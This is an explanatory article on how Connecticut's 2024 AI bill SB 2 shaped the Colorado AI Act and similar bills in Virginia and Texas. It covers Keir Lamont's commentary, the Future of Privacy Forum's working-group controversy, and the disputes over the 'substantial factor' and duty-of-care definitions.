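# Keir Lamont on how Connecticut's SB 2 became a model for AI bills in other states

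## Keir Lamont and the Connecticut bill

In February 2024 James Maroney, a Democratic state senator in Connecticut, introduced Senate Bill 2 (SB 2), which aimed to stop artificial intelligence systems from discriminating against people in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing and health care. The bill failed that May. Nine days later Colorado enacted a very similar bill. Legislators in Virginia and Texas considered their own versions, but by mid-2026 governors and legislatures had vetoed, rewritten or repealed most of these measures. Connecticut enacted an AI law in May 2026, but Marmor, Serafino and Sisto (2026) of the law firm Holland & Knight point out that it does not address "algorithmic discrimination".

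Keir Lamont wrote about these bills while legislators were still debating them. In December 2024 he was Senior Director for U.S. Legislation at the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a policy organization in Washington, and every two weeks he wrote The Patchwork Dispatch, a newsletter on state privacy and AI law. (Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, who opposed SB 2, is a different person.) He had earlier worked at the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, and at an Ohio State University program on data and governance. He has since left the FPF post. FPF's staff page, *Keir Lamont*, now describes the job in the past tense, though *Keir Lamont, CIPP/US*, a conference speaker profile from IAPP, the main professional association for privacy specialists, still listed him there in 2025.

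Lamont came to AI bills from privacy law, where he had spent years watching legislatures borrow each other's texts. For a long time, most states that passed a general privacy law worked from one draft written in Washington State. Lamont called that era the "Pax Washingtonia", Bracy reports in *2024 in US state privacy law*. It ended in 2024, the same year that legislatures saw "an influx of hundreds of AI bills", according to Stauss and Lamont's *Retrospective*. In September 2023, The Patchwork Dispatch's *State Privacy Updates* advertised news of consumer privacy only; by the end of 2024, the newsletter advertised news of "consumer privacy and AI". Lamont's Bluesky account shows that "AI" was dropped from the newsletter's title in March 2025.

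The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF, 2025) calls itself a global non-profit focused on data protection, AI and data governance. In *Consumer Perspectives Policy Principles for a Federal Data Privacy Framework*, its chief executive, Polonetsky (2019), told a US Senate committee that foundations and more than 150 companies supported FPF. FPF praised SB 2, but it also worked with the bill's sponsor, Maroney, who chaired the multistate working group of lawmakers that FPF convened.

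The praise, which is easy to misattribute, came from Tatiana Rice, then Deputy Director for U.S. Legislation at the Future of Privacy Forum. In *Setting the Stage*, its post on the bill's passage through the state Senate, she called SB 2 "a groundbreaking step towards comprehensive AI regulation", and in a CT Mirror op-ed she called it "a meticulously crafted response to the complexities of AI regulation". Lamont's own writing from the end of that year is drier. It deals mostly with Colorado's version and explains what the terms mean and where the two sides disagree.

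### What the 2024 bill would have required

Supporters described SB 2 as "risk-based", meaning that its main duties applied only when an AI system was used in important decisions. A company that used a model to rank job applicants would have had nearly all of these duties, but it would have had none of them if it used the same model to forecast its warehouse stock.

The bill drew that line with two definitions. *Connecticut Senate Bill 2 Two-Pager Cheat Sheet* (Rice, 2024) sets out the version that the Senate passed, section by section. In that version, a *consequential decision* was one that significantly affected a person's access to education, employment, lending and other financial services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services, or the cost or terms of these. The definition also covered assessments in criminal cases. A *high-risk AI system*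 was any system that made such a decision or was a *substantial factor* in making it. A factor was substantial if it helped in making the decision and could change the outcome.

A human at the end of the process did not, then, take a system outside the bill. If a manager reads a score and the score could tip the choice, the system is covered. Lamont explained the same two-part test, in its Colorado form, in The Patchwork Dispatch's *State Privacy & AI News* of December 27, 2024, and called the degree of autonomy a system needs before the law applies "a key issue in the AI debate". Connecticut's drafters had moved on this point themselves. In mid-April, as CBIA's *Senate Refers Amended AI Bill to Judiciary Committee* (2024) records, the bill still covered only systems that were a "controlling factor", which is a harder test to meet. (CBIA is the Connecticut Business & Industry Association,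 the state's main business lobby.)

The bill targeted *algorithmic discrimination*. Lamont, again describing the Colorado text, says the term covers "unlawful discrimination or impact" that results from using such a system and affects people because of a protected trait, such as race, age or disability. The word "impact" extends the term to cases where a company's software treats people differently even if the company didn't intend it.

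SB 2 divided responsibility for preventing this between the *developer*, who builds a system or substantially modifies it, and the *deployer*, who uses it on people. The 2024 edition of the Future of Privacy Forum's *Five Big Questions (and Zero Predictions) for the U.S. State Privacy Landscape* traced this split to a 2023 California bill, AB 331, which had borrowed it from frameworks abroad. AB 331 failed on its first attempt, but the column described it as already "influential" among policymakers in other states. AB 331 also used the "controlling factor" test.

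CBIA's *Senate Approves Sweeping AI Legislation* (2024) offers a useful case to follow through the bill: an employer buys hiring software from a vendor, Company A, and screens applicants with it. Company A is the developer. It would have had to give the employer documentation covering

- what the software is for, and its known or foreseeable risks;
- a summary of the data that trained it, and its possible biases;
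- how well it performs, and what Company A had done to reduce the risks.

Company A would also have had to keep a public summary of its high-risk systems and how it managed the risk of discrimination. The handover makes sense because an employer that buys finished software usually cannot inspect the training data and, without the vendor's documents, has little to base its own assessment on.

The employer, as deployer, had more duties. It needed a risk management policy that named the people and procedures for finding and reducing algorithmic discrimination. It also had to complete an impact assessment every year and after each intentional and substantial modification of the system. The assessment had to cover the system's purpose, its input and output data, its performance, the risk of discrimination, the steps taken to reduce that risk, and the monitoring after launch. The employer could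 use an assessment done to comply with another law, and had to keep each assessment for at least three years. It also had to tell the public that it used such a system.

Applicants would have had rights at two moments. Before the employer used the software on them, they were to get notice that it would play a part in the decision, with a statement of its purpose and nature. If the employer was also subject to Connecticut's data privacy law, the notice had to mention the existing right to opt out of profiling for decisions made wholly by machine. The other rights began only if the decision went against the applicant:

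- an explanation giving the principal reason, the degree to which AI contributed to it, the data used and where those data came from;
- a chance to correct personal data that were wrong;
- an appeal, with review by a human "if technically feasible".

SB 2 also imposed a general *duty of care*, which required developers and deployers to use reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. Companies tend to dislike such open-ended standards because they learn what "reasonable" means only when someone sues. The bill softened this one with a rebuttable presumption. If a company had complied with the bill's specific requirements, a court would presume that it had taken reasonable care unless the state proved otherwise. For a company with its documents in order, the duty would probably have worked more like a checklist than like ordinary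 negligence law.

Only the attorney general could enforce the bill, which was a concession. The committee version had let individuals take complaints to the state's Commission on Human Rights and Opportunities. CBIA called this "a back-door private right of action", and an amendment of April 17 removed it. The commission kept its powers under existing discrimination law, where the presumption of reasonable care would not have helped a company. Companies also had 60 days to cure an alleged violation before facing a case, but this right was to end on June 30, 2026, five months after the law was due to take effect.

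Another protection drew on the AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. According to FPF's post on the Senate vote, a company could raise compliance with the framework as a defense. Rice's fact sheet shows that compliance alone would not have been enough. The company had to have found the violation through its own testing, including red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail), fixed it, and otherwise complied with the NIST framework or another recognized one.

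CBIA and Rice disagree about how the bill would have treated small firms. It made an exception for deployers with fewer than 50 full-time employees that did not train the system on their own data. According to CBIA, the exception freed these firms from all the reporting and notice requirements and from enforcement. Rice, who cites the subsection, says they would not have needed a risk management program or an impact assessment, but that the duty of care, the notices and the individual rights still applied. Her account of the text is more careful, but CBIA's practical complaint is stronger than its summary. Hiring software often needs tuning on an employer's own records, and the bill did not define "training", so a firm with twenty employees could have lost the exception by setting up the product in the normal way.

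Some parts of SB 2 were not risk-based in this sense, and few of the objections were about them. The bill required anyone deploying a system that interacts with consumers to tell them that it was AI, and it required developers to make synthetic content detectable, whatever its purpose. It also penalized deceptive deepfakes in elections and the spread of fake intimate images, and it set up AI training for residents.

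### Defeat in Connecticut, enactment in Colorado

The bill began with wide support. LegiScan's *An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a record of its votes, shows that the General Law Committee approved it 22 to 0 on March 12. The Senate passed it 24 to 12 on April 24, with every Republican opposed. Maroney made concessions between the two votes. The committee text, the Connecticut General Assembly's *Substitute Bill No. 2* (2024), set the duty of care to begin on July 1, 2025. An April 17 amendment moved the date for high-risk systems to October 2025, and the version that passed moved it to February 2026. The April 17 amendment also narrowed a duty to alert the attorney general, so that a company had to report discrimination it had discovered but no longer a "reasonable likelihood" of it.

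None of this satisfied Governor Ned Lamont, who thought the bill was premature, better left to Congress or a group of states, and a risk to a state trying to attract technology companies. His office spoke of a "fast moving space" and of not wanting to "stymie innovation". The Senate vote came two days after a compromise offer failed, according to Connecticut Public's *Senate Democrats pass AI bill over Lamont's objections*. Industry was divided. Microsoft and IBM backed the bill, the Consumer Technology Association opposed it, and Google, by Maroney's account, had gone from opposed to neutral. On the other side, some advocates wanted the Senate to restore a requirement that companies disclose more to consumers before using AI to make decisions about them, Insurance Journal reported.

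The House never voted on the bill. Its Speaker, Matt Ritter, also a Democrat, had warned Maroney that he was unlikely to call it while the governor objected to its first seven sections, which set out companies' duties. After the Senate acted, Ritter said the governor's office would have to say publicly that it would veto the bill. House Republicans had eight amendments ready by April 30, according to BillTrack50's *An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The governor's office threatened a veto, and the bill died when the session ended on May 8. "It's disappointing Connecticut is losing its chance to lead in the AI space," Maroney said, according to Newsday (2024).

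The governor had argued, among other things, that Connecticut would stand alone. On May 17, Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, signed SB 24-205, the Colorado AI Act (Internet & Technology Law, *Consumer Protection Dispatch*, 2024). The law "originated from a similar proposal introduced in Connecticut", according to Connecticut Public's *In writing the country's most sweeping AI law, Colorado focused on fairness*. It covered the same kinds of decision as Connecticut's bill and likewise gave individuals no specific right to sue. Colorado's law only partly eased the fear of being an outlier, because CBIA was concerned about neighboring states, and no other state in the Northeast had proposed anything similar.

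Polis was reluctant to sign Colorado's law, the first enacted on the SB 2 model. He told legislators that he had reservations about its effect on the technology industry, that he would prefer a federal rule, and that the law could apply to companies whose use of AI was not intentionally discriminatory. He asked them to refine it before it took effect in 2026 and to aim it more at software developers than at small companies using their products. Similar concerns had led Connecticut's governor to threaten a veto. A state task force was soon working on changes to the Colorado law.

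In December 2024, Lamont published the 2025 edition of his annual Future of Privacy Forum column, *Five Big Questions (and Zero Predictions) for the U.S. State Privacy Landscape*. He wrote that the Colorado law "may serve as a template for similar state level efforts", but that getting states to agree on one approach "may be complicated", since Colorado would probably amend its law and write further rules before it took effect. Ten days later, he wrote in his newsletter that legislators or regulators would next take up automated decisions in Texas, Virginia, California and, again, Connecticut.

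## How the model passed from state to state

Lamont had named four states where automated decisions would come up next. Seven weeks later, on February 13, 2025, Dean Ball, who writes the AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, listed twelve states where he said lawmakers were considering bills "substantially similar" to Colorado's (*The EU AI Act is Coming to America*, Ball 2025). He thought the similarity could not be chance, and he was right, as legislators had already said publicly. People then argued about who had led the legislators, and one of the suggestions was Lamont's employer.

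### The legislators' account

Maroney says the coordination grew out of privacy law. While states were passing general privacy statutes, technology companies told lawmakers "loud and clear" that they did not want a patchwork of state laws. Maroney concluded that if legislators talked before drafting, they could agree on common concepts and definitions and still adapt the bill to their own states. Pluribus News' *Multistate AI working group swells to more than 200 lawmakers* reports that he was planning a group in May 2023 and that it began meeting that September, with more than 60 lawmakers from over half the states.

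SB 2 came out of these conversations. Shortly before the bill's release, Bloomberg Law's *Connecticut Lawmaker Gains Prominence as States Grapple With AI* (2024) described it as Maroney's work, with help from an informal group of dozens of legislators in other states. Legislators elsewhere had therefore helped shape the Connecticut model before any other state copied it. According to IAPP's *What's next for US state-level AI legislation*, Maroney told a conference ahead of the 2024 sessions that he had been discussing AI with other lawmakers and with FPF.

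In October 2024 the Future of Privacy Forum (2024) formally announced the Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group, which by then had over 200 members from more than 45 states. Maroney chaired its steering committee, which also included three Republicans: Giovanni Capriglione of Texas, Shelley Hughes of Alaska and Fiona McFarland of Florida. Six other members were Democrats: Robert Rodriguez of Colorado, Michelle Maldonado of Virginia, Katie Fry Hester of Maryland, Kristen Gonzalez of New York, and Steve Elkins and Kristin Bahner of Minnesota. The remaining member was Maureen Mahoney, an official from California's privacy agency.

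The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) called itself a "neutral facilitator", and its rules for the group offer some support for that description. According to FPF's question-and-answer page, *Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group*, the steering committee chose the topics and FPF helped it find speakers. Open sessions with outside experts alternated with closed ones for lawmakers and their staff. Participants were not allowed to repeat who had said what, even to other FPF employees. FPF's corporate members had no contact with the group unless the committee invited one of them to speak as an expert.

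On December 12, 2024, the lawmakers published an open letter, *Why now is the time to act on US state AI legislation*, through the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Sixty-two legislators from 32 states signed it. They wanted strong privacy laws as the basis of AI policy, a right for people to know when AI makes a consequential decision about them, and human oversight of important systems. They also said they were working together on bills for 2025 and would release draft models by early January.

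That promise is slightly at odds with FPF's description of the group, which was not supposed to advance "specific policies, frameworks, or proposals". According to both the letter and FPF's page, individual members may write model bills without implying that anyone else in the group endorses them. The distinction holds formally, but many of the people learning together in the meetings were also writing the bills.

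Still, legislators had good reasons of their own to borrow from other states' bills. Adam Kovacevich, who heads the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Axios' *Notes from inside the policy patchwork* (2024) he saw a "huge echo effect among states". He said compliance isn't too difficult when states copy each other's model bills, and that he saw companies helping legislators write those models. If he was right, at least some of the pressure for similar bills came from the businesses that would have to follow them.

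### Where the wording came from

The best evidence of how the text spread is FPF's September 2024 paper *U.S. State AI Legislation* (Rice, Francis and Lamont, 2024), which reviewed the main bills of 2023 and 2024 and found two families. At least seven proposals in 2024, including those in Connecticut, Colorado and Virginia, used the term "high-risk artificial intelligence system". At least ten, including bills in California, Washington and Oklahoma, used "automated decision tool" or a similar term. The second family goes back to California's AB 331.

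The phrase "substantial factor" first appeared in SB 2 in 2024, Rice and colleagues write, and Colorado's legislators then put it in their law. Drafters generally took their definition of AI from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries. They often took the exceptions to "algorithmic discrimination", such as a company testing its own system for bias, from a model bill by the Lawyers' Committee, a civil rights organization.

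Lawmakers also adapted a phrase from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. Almost all the bills applied to decisions with "legal or similarly significant effects", or used similar wording. But the phrase was already common in state privacy laws, including those of Virginia, Colorado and Connecticut, so Connecticut's drafters could have taken it from their own state's law instead.

### Ball's account

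Ball thinks the European connection is much more direct. In his account, American advocates learned from the EU's privacy regulation that states would act when Congress did not, and that privacy laws create a profession of people who write impact assessments and risk plans. He says that when algorithmic discrimination became the leading concern in AI policy, before ChatGPT, the same academics, activists, legislators, lobbyists and consultants settled on a plan in which Europe would pass a sweeping AI Act and American states would follow with narrower laws that had the same structure. Ball calls FPF and its working group the "proximate cause" of the sudden increase in bills, and says FPF's role is in many ways to bring European technology regulation into American legislatures.

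Cost gave Ball a practical reason to press the point. The Center for European Policy Studies had estimated that the AI Act could add as much as 17% to what a company spends on AI, though 5 to 15% would be more usual. Ball took those figures as a rough guide to what the American bills would cost, and judged the bills' benefits too modest to justify the expense.

Ball's list of twelve states shows less than it seems to. California's entry was "forthcoming" legislation and agency rules, and Iowa's bill did not yet have a number. California also had its own line of bills, which began before the working group's first meetings in September 2023. Ball concedes that the bills on the list "vary considerably". In its February 2025 newsletter, *CFA State AI & Privacy Update #4*, the Consumer Federation of America praised New Mexico's bill as "strong and promising" but complained that Virginia's was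 "full of loopholes".

The signatures on the open letter only partly fit Ball's theory. Legislators from ten of the twelve states on his list had signed, all but Iowa and Nebraska. But so had legislators from 22 states that are not on the list, and only one of those, Colorado, already had such a law. Belonging to the group may have made a bill more likely, but in most states it did not lead to one that Ball counted.

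Ball next cites the steering committee, writing that "nearly every" state legislator on it had introduced a bill about algorithmic discrimination in consequential decisions. With Colorado added, his list of states covers six of the ten legislators: Maroney, Rodriguez, Maldonado, Capriglione, Hester and Gonzalez. It does not include Alaska, Florida or Minnesota, where the other four served. Those four may have introduced bills in earlier sessions, but Ball does not name any. Six of ten is still a lot, and it would be strange if the committee had nothing to do with it. But one would also expect this result if legislators who already wanted such a law had volunteered to serve on the committee.

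The comparison of texts is Ball's best evidence. He sets Virginia's bill, HB 2094, beside the EU AI Act and quotes the passages that release a system from "high-risk" status. In both, a system escapes if its intended purpose is one of four things:

| EU AI Act | Virginia's HB 2094 |
|---|---|
| A "narrow procedural task" | The same |
| Improving the result of a human activity that is already complete | The same |
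| Detecting patterns in decisions, or departures from earlier patterns, if the system is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review | The same, without the condition about human review |
| Preparing for an assessment relevant to one of the Act's listed uses | Preparing for an assessment relevant to a "consequential decision" |

Virginia's bill lists the same four exemptions as the EU AI Act, in the same order and nearly the same words. Someone must have copied them, either from the Act or from another bill that had already borrowed them. But these provisions limit what the law covers, and Virginia's version is looser than the Act's because it drops the condition on human review. The passage is therefore good evidence that European text made its way into an American bill, but poor evidence that the bill is as strict as the Act.

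The two texts are less alike in other places. Both require an impact assessment, but the European assessment must cover how long and how often a company will use the system and which groups of people it is likely to affect. The passages that Ball quotes from Virginia's bill deal mainly with the risk of discrimination and whether the company uses the system as its developer intended. Lawyers at Shook, Hardy & Bacon, in *Virginia's Artificial Intelligence Bill Nears the Finish Line*, thought that the Virginia and Colorado measures had a "much narrower focus" than the AI Act because they aimed to prevent discrimination that was already unlawful. Ball thinks the American bills went further than Europe in one respect, since almost all of them exposed developers to liability for negligence just as the EU was backing away from an AI liability law of its own.

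His description fits Texas best. MultiState's *Texas Proposal Targets AI Developers, Deployers, and Distributors*, an October 2024 article from a government relations firm, shows that Capriglione's first draft combined the familiar duty of care with a list of banned uses, including social scoring and subliminal manipulation. It also put duties on distributors. *Texas Legislature to Consider Sweeping AI Legislation in 2025*, a post on the law firm Covington & Burling's blog Inside Privacy, traced the draft to both the Colorado law and the AI Act. Orrick's *The Texas Responsible AI Governance Act* (2025) likewise described the draft's risk-based approach as modeled on the European one.

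Shared wording like this can show that text was copied, and dates can often show in which direction, but the wording can't identify who copied it or who asked for it. The Virginia exemptions would read the same whether an FPF employee supplied them, Maldonado's staff found them in another state's draft, or a company's lobbyist requested them because they narrow the law. Telling these apart would require drafts, emails or the memories of those involved, and the working group's rules kept much of its discussion private.

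Ball points out that FPF's staff wrote supportive op-eds, as Tatiana Rice did for SB 2, and that legislators in the group thanked them publicly. A month after SB 2 died, Maroney joined the leadership council of FPF's Center for Artificial Intelligence, as the Connecticut Senate Democrats' *State Senator James Maroney Joins Leadership Council of Future of Privacy Forum* (2024) announced. Rice and colleagues state in their report that FPF "directly engaged with state policymakers on numerous proposals", besides helping to convene the group, so FPF was more than a host. Ball says it is "impossible to say who 'led'" the bills, and only that he finds it hard to believe FPF was entirely neutral. The evidence supports his doubt about FPF's neutrality, but not the claim that FPF caused the bills.

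### FPF withdraws

Jules Polonetsky, chief executive of the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), replied to critics in a statement on FPF's website on February 25, 2025, without naming Ball. He wrote that FPF "does not work to import European-style regulation into US states" and that he agreed with Vice President JD Vance that the European model would not suit the United States. He also said that lawmakers had driven the group's agenda and that government grants had not paid for FPF's work with it.

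Polonetsky was most specific in his denial about Texas, saying that FPF "did not play any role" in Capriglione's bill and had taken no position on it. Capriglione had held hearings in the state and worked instead with the Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank once led by Brooke Rollins, President Trump's agriculture secretary.

Others saw a closer link between the Texas bill and the group. MultiState had called the October draft a likely preview of the model bills that the 200 lawmakers were developing. Scott Babwah Brennen, who publishes annual reviews of state technology law, later said that Capriglione had introduced "basically a version of the multi-state working group bill" (Lima-Strong, 2025, *How US States Are Shaping AI Policy Amid Federal Debate*). In January 2025, while FPF was still the convener, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy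 organization, presented to the group. EPIC (2025) reported that the organizers had asked for its views on the Connecticut and Texas bills in particular.

None of this contradicts Polonetsky outright. Capriglione could have used ideas from his colleagues and written the bill with a Texas think tank while FPF's staff stayed out of it. But "any role" is a broad phrase for an organization that was convening meetings where lawmakers discussed the bill. If Polonetsky is right, Ball's theory also has a problem, because the most European of these bills came from a Republican working with a conservative think tank, and FPF was not needed to bring the AI Act to Texas.

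Polonetsky conceded no error, but he ended by announcing that FPF would withdraw from its work with the group because misperceptions about it could harm FPF's wider mission.

The criticism continued on April 7, 2025, when Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Polonetsky (2025). (Brennen, speaking from memory in July, placed the split after Cruz's intervention, but FPF had left six weeks before the letter.) Cruz was mainly interested in two federal grants that FPF had received in February 2024. FPF had announced them as support for President Biden's executive order on AI. After President Trump rescinded the order, Cruz wrote, FPF changed the announcement's title and removed its references to equity.

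Cruz then wondered how far the grants had influenced FPF's "state advocacy efforts", and objected that FPF would not name the group's members beyond the steering committee. In a footnote, he listed the Virginia, Texas and Colorado measures among those "developed with FPF's assistance". Polonetsky had written the opposite about Texas, and Cruz cited no document to support his claim about that state. He did cite FPF's comment letter on SB 2 and Rice's post about the Colorado law, which show that FPF took part in the public debate over both. Cruz asked for three things by April 21: the names of everyone at FPF who had worked with the group, a list of its meetings, and a list of web pages that FPF had changed since November 5, 2024. Such records could do more to settle the question than another comparison of bill texts.

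On September 26, 2025, Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy held the first session of its State AI Policy Forum, which gave state legislators another place to meet. The forum does a similar job to the earlier group and has similar arrangements, with invited legislators and staff, a steering committee of lawmakers, and a rule against attributing remarks. But Princeton did not announce it as a takeover of FPF's role. Kshirsagar (2025), in *The State AI Policy Forum*, presented it as Princeton's own new project and did not mention the earlier group. Pluribus News' *State lawmakers convene to tackle AI policy challenges* also called it new.

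### Lamont on copying

Polonetsky answered for FPF in February 2025, and Lamont's own remarks relate to the dispute only indirectly. He wrote the 2024 report with two colleagues, so the sentence about FPF engaging directly with policymakers is partly his. His other relevant remarks are mostly about privacy, where he treats copying as the ordinary way states make law. In the December 27 issue of The Patchwork Dispatch, he described New Hampshire's privacy law as essentially Connecticut's, a South Carolina bill as modeled on Florida's, and an Oklahoma bill as a "time capsule" of California's original act.

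Lamont told Axios in September 2024 that most companies could build one compliance operation to cover the variations between state privacy laws, and that there was "much more alignment between these laws than many folks had expected". This is close to Maroney's argument for the working group, although Lamont was not talking about AI bills. He also warned that Maryland's new privacy law, which put tighter limits on collecting personal information, raised the possibility of "much more divergences".

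Capriglione filed his bill as HB 1709 on December 23, 2024, and Lamont reported it in the same issue of the newsletter. He introduced Capriglione as the main author of Texas's privacy law and mentioned neither the working group nor Europe. He focused on how much the text had changed since October, "likely reflecting input from a broad cross section of industry stakeholders".

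## Which decisions and which systems the bills cover

The December 27, 2024 issue of Lamont's newsletter, The Patchwork Dispatch, covered the Texas bill and a meeting held a week earlier, at which two coalitions proposed specific amendments to the Colorado AI Act to the state's AI task force. Lamont called the meeting "particularly informative" and explained the coalitions' disagreements over the definition of algorithmic discrimination, the "substantial factor" test and the duty of care. The coalitions also disagreed about consumer rights, notices and enforcement, but he did not write up all of those disputes. He thought anyone who wanted to work productively on the bills and rules coming in other states would need to understand these disagreements.

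One coalition consisted of thirteen labor, consumer and civil rights groups, including the ACLU of Colorado, a Teamsters local and Consumer Reports. The other consisted of the Colorado Technology Association, TechNet and the Colorado Chamber of Commerce. The Colorado Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force was not neutral. According to its *Report and Recommendations* (2025), its members included the two people who presented for the public interest groups, Matt Scherer and Grace Gedye, and Lamont's colleague Tatiana Rice.

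A hypothetical case helps show how the wording applies. An employer receives 200 applications for a job, software ranks them, and a recruiter interviews the top 20. The recruiter can ignore the ranking but rarely does.

### Discrimination and the duty of care

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) defined algorithmic discrimination as any condition in which the use of an AI system results in "unlawful differential treatment or impact" that disfavors people because of a protected trait. An earlier draft, the Colorado Senate Judiciary Committee's *Senate Committee of Reference Amendment* (2024), would have extended the term to a system that "materially increases the risk" of such treatment, even if nobody had suffered it yet.

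Business groups wanted to tie the term to violations of existing state and federal discrimination law. *Proposals to Amend SB 24-205 as Enacted* (2024), by the Colorado Technology Association, TechNet and Colorado Chamber of Commerce, cites consistency with those laws and the act's "potentially vague" wording as reasons. The act already required the treatment to be unlawful, but a lawyer could read "unlawful" as applying only to "differential treatment", so any uneven impact might count. Companies would rather not wait for a court to decide which reading is right.

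The other coalition objected less to the definition than to the remedy. Like SB 2, the act imposed a duty of care on both developers and deployers, with a rebuttable presumption in favor of companies that met its other requirements. (Lamont's summary mentions only developers.)

The public interest coalition's slides, *Colorado AI Act (SB 24-205)*, called instead for a ban on selling or using discriminatory decision systems. The coalition argued that American law prohibits discrimination whether or not anyone took care to prevent it, and that the Supreme Court settled fifty years ago that intent is not required. It therefore thought a duty of care would signal a laxer standard for software, even though one biased system could violate the rights of thousands or even millions of people. In a joint letter published by the Consumer Federation of America (2024), the groups also asked legislators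 to remove the act's "unnecessary and overbroad" presumptions and defenses.

The tech associations, by contrast, wanted developers to be responsible only for known risks, because the act as written required developers to predict how other people would use their products. They also wanted to replace the presumption with a firm rule that a company complying with the act's requirements "shall be deemed" to have used reasonable care.

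Suppose the ranking software marks down older applicants but the employer has all its documents in order. Under the act, the attorney general could still win by proving that the employer had not been careful. The associations' rule would have cleared the employer because it had complied, while the coalition's ban would have made it liable however careful it had been. Limiting developers' responsibility to known risks also means that a vendor that never tested its product for age bias might face less liability than one that did.

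In February 2025, the task force reported "firm disagreements" over the duty of care, including whether to keep it. It thought the two sides might have to settle what companies must do about algorithmic discrimination before they could agree on how to define it.

### How much the software has to matter

Lamont summarized the substantial factor test as "think 'human in the loop'". The output had to assist in making the decision and be capable of changing the outcome. His short account left out a sentence the Colorado General Assembly had added, which extended "substantial factor" to any content, prediction or recommendation about a person that is "used as a basis" for a consequential decision.

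The act therefore applies to the hiring software, even though the recruiter drew up the final list. The applicant in 21st place misses an interview because of the ranking.

The main objection to this wording is that it also covers much more ordinary software. If the recruiter had no ranking tool but used a general office assistant to shorten cover letters, a clumsy summary could lose someone an interview. The recruiter would therefore be relying on output capable of altering the outcome. Unless an exemption applied, an employer of any size would have to notify applicants about a program it had bought for writing emails, and a larger employer would also have to complete an annual impact assessment.

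The tech associations wanted to clarify the test, which Lamont called a key issue, but they had not agreed how and had no new wording to offer that day. The slides for their presentation, *Proposals to Improve SB24-205* (Champoux, 2024), listed "substantial factor" both among the key proposals and among those "subject to further review".

BSA, a trade group for business software companies, marked up a copy of the act. Its version, *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), defines a substantial factor as one that "alters the outcome", rather than one that could alter it. It also redefines a high-risk system as one specifically designed or substantially modified "with the intended purpose of making" a consequential decision.

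BSA's version would sensibly exclude the office assistant. It would probably also exclude the ranking software, because the vendor could say that its product only ranks people and the recruiter decides. The word "alters" would also be hard to apply. To show that the ranking changed the result for the applicant in 21st place, the attorney general would need to know whom the recruiter would have picked without it, which even the recruiter may not know.

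The public interest coalition told the task force that narrowing the test, or going back to "controlling factor", would "eviscerate the law". It argued that applicants usually don't know a company is using such software, and that the company has reasons not to tell them, since these systems are unpopular and attract regulators. If the law applies only when software dominates a decision, the company itself judges whether its software does. It can say that the score was one factor among many and that a manager made the final decision, even if the manager approves whatever the software recommends. The company then discloses nothing, so nobody outside it knows there is a judgment to challenge.

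The coalition's evidence came from New York City, where an ordinance on hiring software covers only systems that effectively replace or dominate human decisions. Researchers had found that companies almost entirely ignored it. This is an example of what the coalition feared, but the slides also list weak enforcement as a cause, and New York's experience alone can't show how much of the failure was due to the definition.

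Most of the coalition's members would have preferred a broader test than Colorado's, such as one in a recent California law that covers systems "used to assist or replace human discretionary decisionmaking". They also threatened to propose something similar if the task force reopened the definition. They regarded the existing text as a compromise, so each side had some reason to fear a new negotiation. At the task force's last hearing, on January 31, 2025, some members still wanted to widen the definition and others to narrow it, according to Byte Back's *Colorado AI Impact Task Force Holds Final Hearing and Issues Report*.

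### Decisions and exemptions

The coalitions were closer on which decisions should count as consequential. The Colorado General Assembly had listed eight of the areas in SB 2, from education and employment to legal services. A decision was consequential if it had a "material legal or similarly significant effect" on whether a person got one of these things, or on its cost or terms. The Judiciary Committee draft had also listed criminal cases, as SB 2 did in 2024, and essential utilities such as electricity and internet access.

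The phrase "employment opportunity" is vague. It surely covers an interview, but it might also cover a place on a training course or a better shift. The tech associations proposed limiting it to decisions that significantly affect "hiring, promotion, termination, or pay", and limiting housing to buying or renting a primary residence. The hiring software would still be covered, but a program that assigns shifts might not be. The task force thought the two sides could agree on a more exact list, as long as it included uses that significantly affect consumers and workers.

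The act had two groups of exemptions that worked very differently. One was a list of familiar technologies, including calculators, spreadsheets, spell-checkers and firewalls, which were exempt unless they made a consequential decision or were a substantial factor in one. But a system that did neither was already not high-risk, so the list may have reassured people without exempting anything. The list also included chatbots with a suitable use policy, but a chatbot would have lost its exemption if a recruiter relied on it to choose applicants.

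The other group had no such condition. It exempted any system intended for a "narrow procedural task", and any system intended to detect patterns in decisions, or departures from them, if it was not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without sufficient human review. If the recruiter chose 20 people first and software then checked the choices for unusual patterns, the software could be exempt. A program that only sorted out incomplete applications would probably count as doing a narrow procedural task. It is less clear whether ranking would count, because the act did not define the phrase. Consumer Reports, which supported signing the bill, warned that companies might claim that software for "screening out resumes" does only a narrow procedural task.

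The associations' draft also exempts a "preparatory task" to an assessment relevant to a consequential decision. In the hiring case, this exemption could matter more than any change to "substantial factor". A vendor could describe ranking as preparation for the recruiter's assessment, and the law would no longer apply even though the ranking had ended 180 applicants' chances.

The coalition found many of the existing exemptions either irrelevant to decision-making software or worryingly vague. It thought the drafters had taken them from SB 2 and the EU's AI Act, which covered many more uses of AI than Colorado's law did.

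### Texas and Virginia

Texas began with the broadest test. Capriglione's draft of October 2024 applied to systems that were a "contributing factor" in a consequential decision, meaning a factor intended "to be considered solely or with other criteria" or to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors. Inside Privacy judged the draft's scope "arguably broader" than Colorado's because of this test. The public interest coalition quoted the definition approvingly in Colorado on December 20, three days before Capriglione filed HB 1709.

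Under that wording, the software would still be high-risk even if the recruiter read all 200 applications closely and treated the ranking as a minor consideration. Employers would gain little from token human review, since even genuine review would not exempt a system from the law. But the law would probably also cover the office assistant that shortens cover letters, if the employer meant the recruiter to consider its summaries.

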